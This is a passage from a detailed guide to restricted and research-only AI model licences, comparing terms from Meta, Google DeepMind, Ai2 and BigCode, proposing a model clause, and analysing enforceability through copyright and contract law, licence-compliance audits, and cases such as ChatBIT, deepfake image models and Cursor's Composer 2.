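|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may accept | Anyone, alone or for an employer, though Meta approved each request for OPT-175B's weights | People working for non-commercial organisations, if Google approves | Any adult or organisation | Anyone |
| Permitted purpose | Non-commercial research, outside a list of banned uses | Non-commercial work | Any internal use outside a list of banned uses | Any use outside a list of banned uses |
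| "Non-commercial" | Not defined | No link to commercial activities, including research for a company | No such limit | No such limit |
| Sharing the weights | Allowed for non-commercial research | Only within the organisation | Forbidden, even as a hosted service | Allowed, including for profit |
| Modified versions | Same limits as the original | No sharing of weights outside the organisation | Internal use only, including distilled models | Same banned uses, including for distilled models |
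| Outputs | No commercial use | No training of similar models | No training of a similar model for release | BigCode claims no rights, but the banned uses apply |
| Flow-down | A copy of the licence with every copy of the model | Output terms travel with published results | Not needed, because users may not share | Banned uses, or similar ones, in every later agreement |
| Publication | No separate clause | Allowed, with notice of any changes | Machine-written text must carry a label | Machine-written public content must carry a label |
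| Ending and deletion | Automatic after a breach, or by notice; no duty to delete | Google keeps download records to investigate breaches | By notice, after 30 days to correct a serious breach; users must delete all copies | Perpetual, if users respect the banned uses; no duty to delete |

Ai2 has three licences for datasets and models, with terms that depend on how risky it considers the dataset or model. Users may share a low-risk model and anything they make from it. They may share what they make from a medium-risk model but not the model itself, and they may share neither if the model is high-risk. The medium-risk rule is odd, because a user who changes the weights slightly can share a nearly identical model. But anyone who shares a derivative must pass on the restrictions, and Ai2 asks them to fill in a short public report on the derivative's intended use.

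A bank could use a high-risk Ai2 model internally to make money but could not give it to a university. If the developer's main fear is that dangerous weights will spread, this restriction is better than Meta's, which lets researchers distribute copies but excludes harmless businesses. Ai2 relies mainly on community norms to enforce its licences, with lawsuits in support, according to its account of how it built them. It may publicly name anyone who violates the use restrictions and doesn't fix the violation within 30 days.

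Some of the high-risk licence's text would be risky to copy. Ai2 keeps all rights in whatever users make from the model, so a researcher who spent a year fine-tuning it might own none of the result. The termination clause also refers repeatedly to "this MR Agreement", which is the medium-risk licence. A court might well overlook the mistake, but a developer shouldn't have to rely on that.

OpenRAIL has had similar criticism. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) questions whether the licence was designed more to express ethical concern than to pursue people who use models unethically. Developers can combine the two approaches with the RAIL Initiative's *RAIL license generator frontend*, which offers a RAIL licence that restricts a model to academic and research purposes.

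### Which terms are still in use

Meta gave up the research-only approach for its main models with the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, published on 18 July 2023, which lets most companies use the model commercially. The licence covers the new model, not earlier ones, so someone with a copy of OPT or the first LLaMA cannot rely on it to put that copy in a product.

AlphaFold 3's weights remain under restricted terms, but Google DeepMind's documentation now puts the code under Apache 2.0, so a company can use the code with weights it has trained itself. Google DeepMind's access form still describes the code as non-commercial. Anyone checking a licence should read the current file that comes with the component, because summaries and forms go out of date.

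Ai2 planned to introduce the ImpACT licences with OLMo, its open language model. In August 2023, Ai2 first put the model's training data, Dolma, under an ImpACT licence. Researchers then used Dolma in ways Ai2 had not expected, such as predicting which data closed models had been trained on. Because these uses needed a more flexible licence, Ai2 moved Dolma in April 2024 to ODC-BY, which mainly requires attribution (Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024)). People who already had the data could use it under the new terms without downloading it again. Ai2 released OLMo's weights under Apache 2.0.

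A developer can loosen terms this way without upsetting anyone, but tightening them in the middle of a study is unfair to the researchers. Under the high-risk ImpACT licence, new terms do not apply to models that users have already downloaded. By contrast, Google DeepMind can change the terms for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, with 14 days' notice, or immediately for legal reasons. Anyone who disagrees with the new terms must stop using the model.

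### Four hard cases

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allow only individuals and non-commercial organisations to use the weights, and only for non-commercial purposes, with an exception for journalism. The terms are unusually detailed, but they still do not clearly answer some questions that arise in ordinary research.

Suppose a university geneticist runs AlphaGenome on DNA from patients with a rare disease, and a drug company's scientist contributes laboratory experiments to the paper. The terms let the geneticist use the model but bar the company scientist from using it at work, even for basic research. They also forbid sharing the model's weights or predictions with a company except indirectly, such as through a scientific publication. The geneticist would therefore probably breach the terms by emailing the co-author the predictions, even in an unpublished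 draft. The geneticist could publish the predictions first or ask Google for permission. If the company is paying for the analysis, publishing first won't help, because the terms also forbid using the model for research on a company's behalf.

AlphaGenome's terms forbid clinical use and reliance on the model for medical advice, so a hospital cannot use it to help choose a patient's treatment, whether or not the hospital makes a profit. Researchers at a non-profit hospital may still test the model on stored samples, but a prediction might suggest that a living patient has a treatable disease. A doctor who treated the patient because of that prediction would breach the terms. Ordering an established test is easier to defend because the doctor would then rely on the test, although Google could argue that the prediction had already influenced the patient's care. BigCode's licence is less strict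 because it forbids only medical advice intended to replace a professional's.

The third case is a professor who used AlphaGenome at a university and now starts a company to sell a genetic test. The terms bar the company from using the weights, even before it has anything to sell. They also bar it from taking over the professor's fine-tuned version or a new model trained to imitate AlphaGenome, because both count as derivatives. The university might want to license a related patent to the company, but the terms forbid using the model in a way that gives a company rights in its outputs. If the professor's team confirmed a prediction in the laboratory, the university can argue that the patent covers the experimental finding and not the prediction. An investor would probably want Google's agreement in writing. The company could avoid the dispute by repeating the work from the start with a commercially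 licensed model.

Finally, a student fine-tunes AlphaGenome on crop DNA and wants to post the new weights on Hugging Face. The terms allow this if the student includes a copy of them, a prominent notice of the changes and a short notice file with set wording. The student may not release the weights under Apache 2.0, which would let companies use them. Before sending the weights privately to one person, the student must make sure that the recipient is a non-commercial organisation, but the terms require no such check for a public upload.

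The student also needs the university's authority to accept the terms. Whoever accepts agrees to cover Google's costs if a violation leads to a claim by someone else, unless the law exempts them. Google limits its own liability to $500.

The student might instead use AlphaGenome's predictions to train a simple model of crop yields. Google DeepMind's terms for the hosted version forbid such training only for models similar to AlphaGenome, so the yield model would be allowed. The terms for the weights, according to their summary, forbid any training they do not expressly permit. They expressly treat imitations of AlphaGenome as derivatives, which users may share under conditions, but do not mention unrelated models. The student could therefore have clearer permission to copy AlphaGenome than to train an unrelated model on its predictions, which is probably the opposite of what Google wanted.

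### Recording who agreed

Someone who finds a model in a shared folder can plausibly say they never saw the licence. A gated download gives the developer a record of who accepted which terms, though a court might not uphold those terms.

Google DeepMind asks applicants for AlphaFold 3's weights for their name, country, organisational email address and Google account. They must also name their non-commercial organisation and link to a website that confirms it exists. Google aims to reply within two or three working days. Each file of weights contains an identifier unique to that application, so Google may be able to trace a leaked copy to the person who requested it. Google may keep the record even if that person deletes their Google account.

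Some institutions add their own checks. Monash University in Australia provides AlphaFold 3's code and databases on its computing cluster, but requires each researcher to apply separately for the weights, even though Google's terms allow colleagues to share a copy within the university. Monash does this so that researchers understand the legal limits, and it suggests legal advice for anyone whose project may have commercial interests.

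Other gates require agreement to the terms, but nobody vets the applicant. For one model under Ai2's medium-risk licence, Hugging Face gives automatic access to anyone who accepts the terms and fills in every field.

Apertus 1.5 adds an acceptable-use policy to the Apache 2.0 licence, and people have to accept it before they can download the weights from Hugging Face (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*). This gate records their acceptance and gives the developers a way to send updates to the people who deploy the model. It covers the versions from each stage of post-training as well as the finished models.

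Apache 2.0 lets users modify, share and sell the model without passing on the acceptable-use policy. If a user puts a copy on another website, the next person to download it gets the Apache 2.0 permissions without having promised to follow the policy. A developer that wants the restrictions to apply to every copy needs a different licence, with a flow-down clause that requires users to pass the restrictions on.

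The Apertus arrangement is still useful for a low-risk model. The developers can warn many users about a fault, and companies get a licence their lawyers already know. Xu and colleagues do not claim that their documents are legally sufficient.

### Which licences people choose

In spring 2026 the analyst firm RedMonk scanned the licence information of about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 70% had no licence, according to RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*. Apache 2.0 was the most common licence, with about 2.5 times as many models as the MIT licence, which is also permissive. The OpenRAIL family came next. Roughly 600,000 models, more than two thirds of those with a licence and about a fifth of the total, had one approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

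If a model is released without a licence and copyright protects its weights, users have no express permission to copy or change them. Researchers who want others to build on their work should therefore choose a licence, even if they want no restrictions.

These figures count uploads, so an abandoned student project has the same weight as a model with millions of users. Some of the labels are wrong. RedMonk found models trained using Llama that uploaders had labelled Apache without the right to grant such broad permission. Some Kimi and Mistral models have a "Modified MIT License" with changes that make it neither MIT nor open source. A user should therefore read the licence itself and check the terms of any earlier model it was built from.

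### The price of restriction

The OSI does not accept research-only licences as open source, because its definition forbids restrictions on who may use software and for what. The definition gives business and genetic research as examples of uses that a licence may not exclude. The definition also rules out OpenRAIL's list of banned uses for the same reason. Programmers can combine open-source components fairly easily because they know that none of the licences will exclude their customers or their field of work. They could not rely on this if every developer added its own exceptions.

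The OSI's definition is a strong argument against calling a restricted model "open source", but a weaker one against restricting the model at all, because it doesn't take into account the harm a particular model could do. A developer can meet the first objection by describing the model accurately, for instance as "weights available for research".

Restrictions on training data can also affect whether a model can be called open source. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, one contributor thought OLMo probably met the OSI's definition of open-source AI after Ai2 changed the licence on Dolma, the model's training data. The contributor took it as agreed that Llama, Falcon and Mistral did not meet it.

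Developers may also lose an exemption under the EU's AI Act. Providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from certain duties to write technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption requires a free and open-source licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute the model, so a developer with research-only terms should not rely on it.

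For most research models, this loss is small. A model that only predicts the effects of DNA changes is unlikely to count as general-purpose, so these duties would not apply to it anyway. Models the Act classes as posing systemic risk don't get the exemption under any licence. A university that releases a general-purpose language model for research loses more, although its users would need much of the same documentation to do good science.

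Restrictions from two licences can add up without contradicting each other, though incompatible terms can cause more trouble. Suppose a researcher trains a small model to imitate both OPT and a BigCode model, using their answers. Meta forbids commercial use of anything OPT produces, and BigCode's list of banned uses also applies to models that imitate its own. The researcher can satisfy both by releasing the new model for non-commercial research with BigCode's list attached.

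The researcher then adds text under a copyleft licence, which requires people to share anything they derive from the text on the same open terms. If this requirement applies to the model, others must be free to use it commercially, which Meta's licence forbids. The researcher would then have to remove one of the sources or keep the model private. Cooley notes that whether the requirement applies to a trained model depends on the facts. Redistributing the text itself can also raise questions of compatibility. In *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, Hugging Face user hac541309 asked whether Wikipedia's copyleft text could be redistributed under Ai2's licence.

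In *Current Model Licensing Practices Are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that the lack of standard model licences leads people to break the terms when they reuse models, and propose a new set called the ModelGo licences. These would help if many developers adopted them, but otherwise they give users another set of terms to reconcile. A developer with ordinary needs should start from a licence that people already use and change as little as possible.

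As with GPT-2, restricting a popular model also encourages others to replace it. In October 2025 a consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University launched OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 that companies can use to develop drugs (Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). A developer that restricts a model to protect its business may get only a year or two of advantage.

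### A model clause

The following text is for a developer that wants to let researchers study and adapt a model but keep it out of products and medical care. A lawyer would need to fit the text to local law and to any agreement covering the training data.

> 1. We permit you, the person and institution named in our access record, to run, study and modify the Model for research that you intend to publish or use in teaching. A company may fund or join this research if it gains no right to use the Model elsewhere and no exclusive right to the results.
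> 2. You may not use the Model or its outputs in a product or paid service, or to decide a patient's care. If an output suggests that a patient is at serious risk, you may tell their doctor, who must check it by other means before acting on it.
> 3. You may share the Model or a version of it only through our access page, where each recipient must accept these terms. A "version" is any model that you fine-tune from the Model or train on its outputs to imitate it.
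> 4. You may publish your findings, including criticism of the Model, without our approval.
> 5. If you breach these terms, we may end this permission 30 days after we notify you in writing, unless you correct the breach first. We may suspend it immediately to prevent serious harm. When it ends, you must delete the Model and every version you hold, and confirm this in writing within 14 days. You may keep your findings and the records that support them.

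The phrase "named in our access record" makes the university responsible as well as the student, as long as someone with authority accepts the licence on the university's behalf. "Intend to publish or use in teaching" replaces the vague word "non-commercial" with something the developer can ask about. The word "intend" protects researchers whose experiments fail and are never published.

The sentence on companies lets the drug company's scientist read the draft and co-author the paper. The phrase "no exclusive right to the results" prevents the company from buying private research through a university. A spin-out could still take part in published research, but the second paragraph would stop it from building its genetic test on the model's outputs. The same paragraph lets a researcher warn a doctor about a possible disease without allowing an unapproved model to be used as a diagnostic tool.

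"Only through our access page" means that every recipient makes a promise directly to the developer, so no intermediary can weaken the wording. The student can still publish the crop model, but the developer has to host it and answer requests promptly. "To imitate it" covers distilled copies but leaves the student free to train the yield model. Without the fourth paragraph, a developer could use the threat of termination to discourage criticism.

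The 30 days give a university time to correct an honest mistake, while immediate suspension is for emergencies such as a stolen copy. "Every version you hold" fills the gap in Meta's OPT licence, and the written confirmation gives the developer something to check. Researchers keep their supporting records so that others can still examine a published result after the permission ends. The developer cannot change the terms later, so researchers can plan a study lasting several years. A developer that fears a particular misuse, such as surveillance, should add a short list of banned uses to the second paragraph, because someone could otherwise do surveillance research and publish it.

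## Enforcing licence terms in law and in practice

If a university spin-out sells a product built on a research-only model and ignores the developer's request to stop, the developer needs a legal right to enforce, which can come from copyright or contract. Copyright lets an owner forbid copying by anyone, including people who have never seen the licence. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, but it can cover things that copyright does not. Most model licences rely on both, and both are uncertain when applied to model weights.

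### Copyright in weights

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American copyright law probably does not protect model weights. Their first reason is authorship. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have had creative control over a work, and it compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing an artist. Henderson and Lemley think engineers who train a model are in much the same position, because the engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights.

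Henderson and Lemley's second reason is that weights are functional. American copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could reply that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, which is just as functional and hard to read. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

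The developer might own other parts of the release. A creative selection of material can have its own copyright, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that filtering a huge web crawl is creative enough, and the United States has no separate right in databases. A developer that had hand-picked a few thousand examples would have a better claim, but it would still have to show that the weights reproduce its selection. That argument would be awkward for an AI company, because it would help the authors and publishers who are suing such companies over copies in their models. The code that runs the model is probably protected by copyright, but users can usually run the same weights with other software.

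This is a prediction about how American courts would rule. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars with similar doubts about Canadian and EU law, but a developer that wants to sue cannot assume that courts in every country would rule the same way.

### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright protects model weights, breaking a licence term is not always infringement. A condition limits the permission itself, while a promise is what the user agrees to do in return. If a licence allows copying the model only for research, a company that copies it for a product has no permission and infringes the copyright. If users also promise to send a yearly report, someone who forgets to send it breaks the contract but does not infringe the copyright.

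Open-source software depends on this distinction. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court treated the terms of an open-source licence as enforceable copyright conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2024 case in which a French appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaching the GPL, a copyleft software licence. Both cases concerned software, so they help a model developer only if copyright also covers model weights.

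Bans on particular uses are harder to enforce as licence conditions than bans on passing on the weights. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A ban on passing on the weights has that connection, but a ban on harassment has much less of one, because the harm comes from what the user does with the model's answers. Writing "this permission applies only if" before the ban makes the developer's intention clearer but may not create that connection.

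| | Copyright | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anyone who copies the model | Only those who agreed |
| What the developer must prove | That it owns a copyright, and that the copying went beyond the permission | That there was an agreement, that the user broke it and, for compensation, what the developer lost |
| Main remedies | A court order to stop; damages, which may include the infringer's profits | Compensation for the developer's loss; sometimes a court order |
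| Main weakness for weights | There may be no copyright | It does not reach strangers, and the loss may be small |

The difference in remedies matters most for free models. If the spin-out earns $2 million from its product, the developer could claim under copyright the profits that came from the infringement. Under contract, it would usually have to show its own loss, which may be almost nothing if it gives the model away and never sells commercial licences. If it offers commercial licences at a published price of $50,000 a year, it can at least claim the unpaid fee. A developer that wants an enforceable research-only licence should therefore consider selling a commercial one as well.

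### Who has agreed

American courts treat online terms differently depending on how users accept them. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), an appeals court said that "clickwrap", where the user has to agree to the terms, is enforceable, but "browsewrap", where the terms merely appear somewhere on a site, is not. Some pages fall between the two, with a notice near a button that anyone who continues accepts the terms. Henderson and Lemley note that people who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages now have to click to agree.

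Clicking to accept a licence does not bind the next person who gets the model. People regularly upload copies of models elsewhere with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy has agreed to nothing with the developer. The developer may have a claim against the uploader for breaking a ban on sharing or leaving out a flow-down clause. But the uploader may be a student with no money, and the contract does not bind a company that profits from the copy.

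Courts can also read terms narrowly. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta sued Bright Data for collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram. The judge rejected the contract claim because Bright Data could get the data without logging in, so the terms for account holders did not cover the collection. By the same reasoning, a developer that gates a model on its own page but leaves an ungated copy on another site weakens its case against anyone who uses that copy.

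### When copyright law overrides a contract

An American developer with a valid contract faces a further obstacle called pre-emption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that would give much the same control as copyright. It can override these claims even when the material isn't copyrighted, because Congress left some things unprotected so that people could copy them.

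Courts disagree about how far licence terms can be enforced. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that forbade commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, unlike copyright, which binds everyone. Many courts have followed it. But in 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to control copying through a contract.

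In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup held that X could not use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling users' public posts, because this would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. He distinguished X's mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. If other judges adopt his reasoning, vetted-partner agreements should be safer than click-through licences.

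Henderson and Lemley apply these cases to three common kinds of term. They expect bans on training competing models to be the least enforceable, since these resemble the Genius claim and also restrict competition. One court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred the customer from competing for 99 years. Non-commercial terms are more likely to be enforced, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. Bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating a real person, are the most likely to be enforced because they protect interests other than control of copying, although courts may still refuse to enforce vague ones.

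A ban on commercial copying works well as a copyright condition if the model weights have copyright, but is vulnerable as a contract term if they do not. A ban on harassment is weak as a copyright condition but stronger as a contract term. A licence with both kinds of ban may be partly enforceable whether or not courts decide that weights have copyright, provided the developer can show that the user agreed to it.

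Other laws do little to help developers enforce licence terms. Under *Van Buren*, misusing material that a person is allowed to access is not computer hacking, and someone who has downloaded the weights can already access all of them. The Copyright Office has said that getting around a model's safeguards does not break the US ban on circumventing copy protection. Trade secret law can help when a partner has promised to keep weights confidential, but it cannot protect weights that the developer has published.

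### What the sceptics leave open

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model creator had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, although some had suspended accounts. By contrast, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counted 139 American copyright suits against AI companies by 31 August 2026. A company that trained on other people's websites, sometimes against the sites' terms, has reason not to sue over its own terms. Winning could strengthen the websites' claims against it, and losing could encourage more courts to adopt Judge Alsup's approach.

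The lack of lawsuits does not make it safe to ignore a licence. Duan and colleagues, who proposed the ModelGo licences, list three views opposed to their own:

- Nobody needs to comply with a model licence while it is uncertain whether models have copyright.
- A licence does not bind someone who never signed or explicitly accepted it.
- A model distilled from another model's answers is not a derivative work, because the answers are not part of the original model.

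Courts may find that model weights have copyright, in which case a company that built a product on a research-only model may have to withdraw it. As a contract, a licence binds only those who accept it. But if the weights have copyright, a person who never accepted the licence has no permission to copy them at all, and is worse off than someone who did. The case against enforcement is strongest for models' answers, since developers generally claim no ownership of them, but this does not help a user who personally promised not to distil the model.

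Henderson and Lemley concede that some terms may hold against people who agreed to them, particularly in courts that follow *ProCD*. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) examines contracts as a way for companies to control what AI systems learn through fine-tuning and use when it is unclear who owns that learning. So "largely unenforceable" fairly describes a public licence on freely shared weights, but it is too strong for a signed agreement with a known partner.

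Scholars also disagree about whether these terms should be enforceable. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses than leave the choice to companies, which are more likely to sue a competitor than a harasser. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, go further and propose that the law void problematic terms and penalise companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Under such a rule, a developer could face penalties for filling its licence with bans it never expected to enforce.

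Some lawmakers rely on licences. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires developers to make their licensees preserve a system that marks AI-made content. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open-weight models, because a user who removes the system may face no effective claim.

### The 2025 audit of models and applications

If developers rarely sue, compliance depends mostly on whether users know and respect the terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared licences along the chain from datasets to models to finished software. They collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face and looked for applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

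For the application stage, they took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched Python files on GitHub for each model's name. They then analysed the structure of the code to confirm that it loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in 136,375 code repositories. They used a scanning program to identify the licences in each repository and a table of compatible licences to check for conflicts with the model's licence.

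They found conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application, or 35.5%. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written specifically for machine learning, often with restrictions on use, and the application had a permissive one. In another 7%, the model had a non-commercial licence and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to an application that also had one.

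The conflict rate depends heavily on how one interprets machine-learning licences. Jewitt and colleagues read them as commonly requiring an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has another licence. The rate was 3.2% when they used the European Commission's compatibility table, which does not cover these restrictions. Leaving out the links from machine-learning to permissive licences lowers their own figure to 5.3% (19,354 of 362,424).

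A conflict between labels is also not necessarily a breach. Many programs download the model from Hugging Face when run. The programmer may put an MIT licence on the code without claiming that it covers the weights, which have their own licence on Hugging Face. The audit did not check whether applications included copies of the weights, so it cannot distinguish these programs from ones that redistribute a model on the wrong terms.

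The 35.5% figure is good evidence that restrictions often disappear from the documents that the next user sees. It does not show that a third of applications break the law or misuse a model, because it cannot measure intent or harm. A programmer who drops a ban on surveillance may never have read it, and may be building an app that has nothing to do with surveillance.

Many of the conflicts would be easy to fix, since the team's software found a compatible licence for the application in 86.4% of cases at this stage. The rest included conflicts that the application's programmer could resolve only by choosing another model.

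*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found a similar drift between models and their fine-tuned descendants. When the licence changed, it tended to go from restrictive, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL, to permissive or copyleft. This is closer to a breach, because someone who uploads a full fine-tuned model is distributing weights. The study infers that pressure towards openness influences developers more than fear of legal action does.

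### The 2026 audit of licence texts

In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues looked at models at the opposite end of the range, those with permissive licences. Even MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause normally require anyone who redistributes a model to keep the licence text and any copyright notice with it.

The team began with 1,922,385 models and kept those with some sign of community interest, known training datasets and at least one confirmed application on GitHub. This produced 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. They then selected the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application each had one of the three permissive labels, and scanned the files for at least 90% of the licence's text and for a copyright notice.

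| | Number checked | Full licence text | Text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the permissively labelled models lacked the full licence text. Well-resourced organisations did no better. Of the 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations, seven had both the text and a notice. The likely cause is the design of the platforms. GitHub's users expect a separate licence file, while Hugging Face lets uploaders state a licence as a label on the model's description page.

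The team also checked whether applications kept the copyright notices from the few models that had everything. The application kept the model's notice in 121 (5.75%) of the 2,104 links between such models and applications. The test matched the notice's exact words, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, so it would miss a credit worded differently. As in the 2025 audit, some applications may not have redistributed the model at all.

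A developer that labels its own model "MIT" but omits the licence text would have trouble suing people for relying on that label, or for failing to pass on a notice it never supplied. Jewitt and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about such models when they warn that, without the text, ordinary copyright may apply and nobody may copy the model without permission. The danger is greater when the uploader built the model from someone else's work and had no right to choose the label.

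The audit does not cover harmful uses, because these licences do not forbid any. Its sample is also unusual, since only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face named their training datasets. The problem the audit found is still easy for a developer to fix. The developer should put the full licence and a copyright notice in the same folder as the weights, so that people who copy the folder also copy the terms.

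### Llama in Chinese military research

Licence scans cannot detect the use of a model for a forbidden purpose. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (November 2024) described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a military assistant. They described it as optimised for dialogue and question answering in the military field, and in their tests it reached about 90% of GPT-4's ability, according to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes*.

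Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama prohibited military use. The company told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized" and broke that policy. Meta could do little else about the copies because the researchers had the weights on their own machines, so there was no account to close. An American company would also be unlikely to get a court order enforced against a foreign army.

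*Beyond the Binary* uses the case as evidence that licence terms often cannot be enforced, and RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, also calls enforcement a challenge. The case is strong evidence that the ban did not stop these researchers, but weaker evidence of military harm, because the reports describe a tool for potential applications, not one in service. The researchers might also have built something similar from another open model. Still, a developer that is seriously worried about foreign armies should withhold the weights, because a clause forbidding military use will not stop those armies from getting a published model.

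### Deepfake models built on licensed bases

Individuals can ignore licence terms as easily as armies can. *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute, reports almost 35,000 publicly downloadable versions of image models made to depict identifiable people. They were on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, with most on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

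According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand*, a summary of the study, 96% of the models targeted women. Many showed signs that their makers intended them for non-consensual sexual images, which the platforms' terms forbade.

The makers started from Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of image models. Stable Diffusion was among the early models released under a behavioural-use licence, and *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that almost all such licences forbid breaking the law. The makers often used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and stores its changes in a small separate file. That file need not contain any of the original weights, so even a developer with copyright in its model might struggle to prove that the file copies it.

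Hawkins and colleagues studied the models' names, descriptions and tags, not the images people made with them, so they could not count illegal images or victims. One person may also have downloaded a model many times, and a model of a celebrity might be used for parody, which some licences would allow. The study therefore does not give a rate of licence breaches, but it shows that licence terms and platform rules together failed to keep thousands of these models off a public site.

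Legal action against some of this conduct has not relied on the licence. In August 2024, the People of California sued Sol Ecom and others, seeking penalties and a court order. Henderson and Lemley cite the complaint's account of how people adapted open image models to make intimate images without consent. The claim relied on California's business law, so it did not depend on whether the defendants had accepted a model licence or whether copyright protected the weights.

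### How developers find out

ChatBIT came to light because its makers published a paper about it. A developer can easily search scientific papers, product announcements and job advertisements for its model's name. It can also search model-sharing sites for uploads that list its model as their base, and compare the licences. Searching these sites finds honest mistakes more easily than deliberate concealment, since uploaders usually supply the information about a model's origins themselves.

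Outsiders sometimes discover what a company has not disclosed. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a user called Fynn had inspected Cursor's network traffic and found the Kimi model's name in plain text.

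An outsider who has read only a model's public licence cannot be sure that a company has breached it, because a separate agreement can replace the public terms. Cursor's Composer 2 appeared to breach the licence for Moonshot's Kimi. A user in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, quoted a clause that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi after users pressed it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement reposted by Willison (2026).

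The hardest breaches to detect leave no public trace. A drug company could use a model licensed only for non-commercial use to choose a molecule on its own computers and never mention the model. Bans on disinformation or harassment are also hard to enforce, because the outputs rarely show which model produced them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) calls for better ways to monitor these clauses, which it found in the licences of 12.1% of the models it examined. A unique identifier in each copy, like the one Google DeepMind puts in AlphaFold 3's weights, can help show who leaked a file but not what someone did with it in private.

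### What to do about a breach

The developer should first save the evidence, including the page, the date, the files and the version of the licence that applied. It should also check its own records for a separate permission, as the Cursor case shows. Then it can write to the user, name the clause and explain how to fix the breach, which for a missing notice might mean supplying a corrected file within 30 days. Many breaches are probably oversights, and a polite letter costs much less than a lawsuit.

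If the user has posted a copy on a website, the developer can ask the site to remove it. The American takedown procedure requires the developer to claim that the copy infringes its copyright. Meta sent GitHub a notice of claimed infringement in March 2023, according to Henderson and Lemley. Sites often comply with such notices without anyone testing the claim in court, but a developer that is unsure whether it owns any copyright should take legal advice first, because it can be liable for a knowingly false notice. Reporting a breach of the site's own rules may work better, because the uploader has accepted those rules and the site can enforce them by deleting the file, whatever the legal status of the weights.

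Closing a hosted account cuts off access to the model, but revoking the licence for downloaded weights only ends the user's permission to use them. A university will probably delete its copy and confirm this in writing, while an anonymous user can keep using theirs.

A lawsuit makes sense when the user is identifiable, clearly accepted the terms, has money and is causing a loss that the developer can prove. The spin-out might meet all four requirements, especially if the university's access record names its founder. The developer would probably claim both breach of contract and copyright infringement, in case one fails. It would also risk a public ruling that its weights are not protected by copyright, which would weaken its licence against everyone else. That risk is a good reason for most developers to settle.

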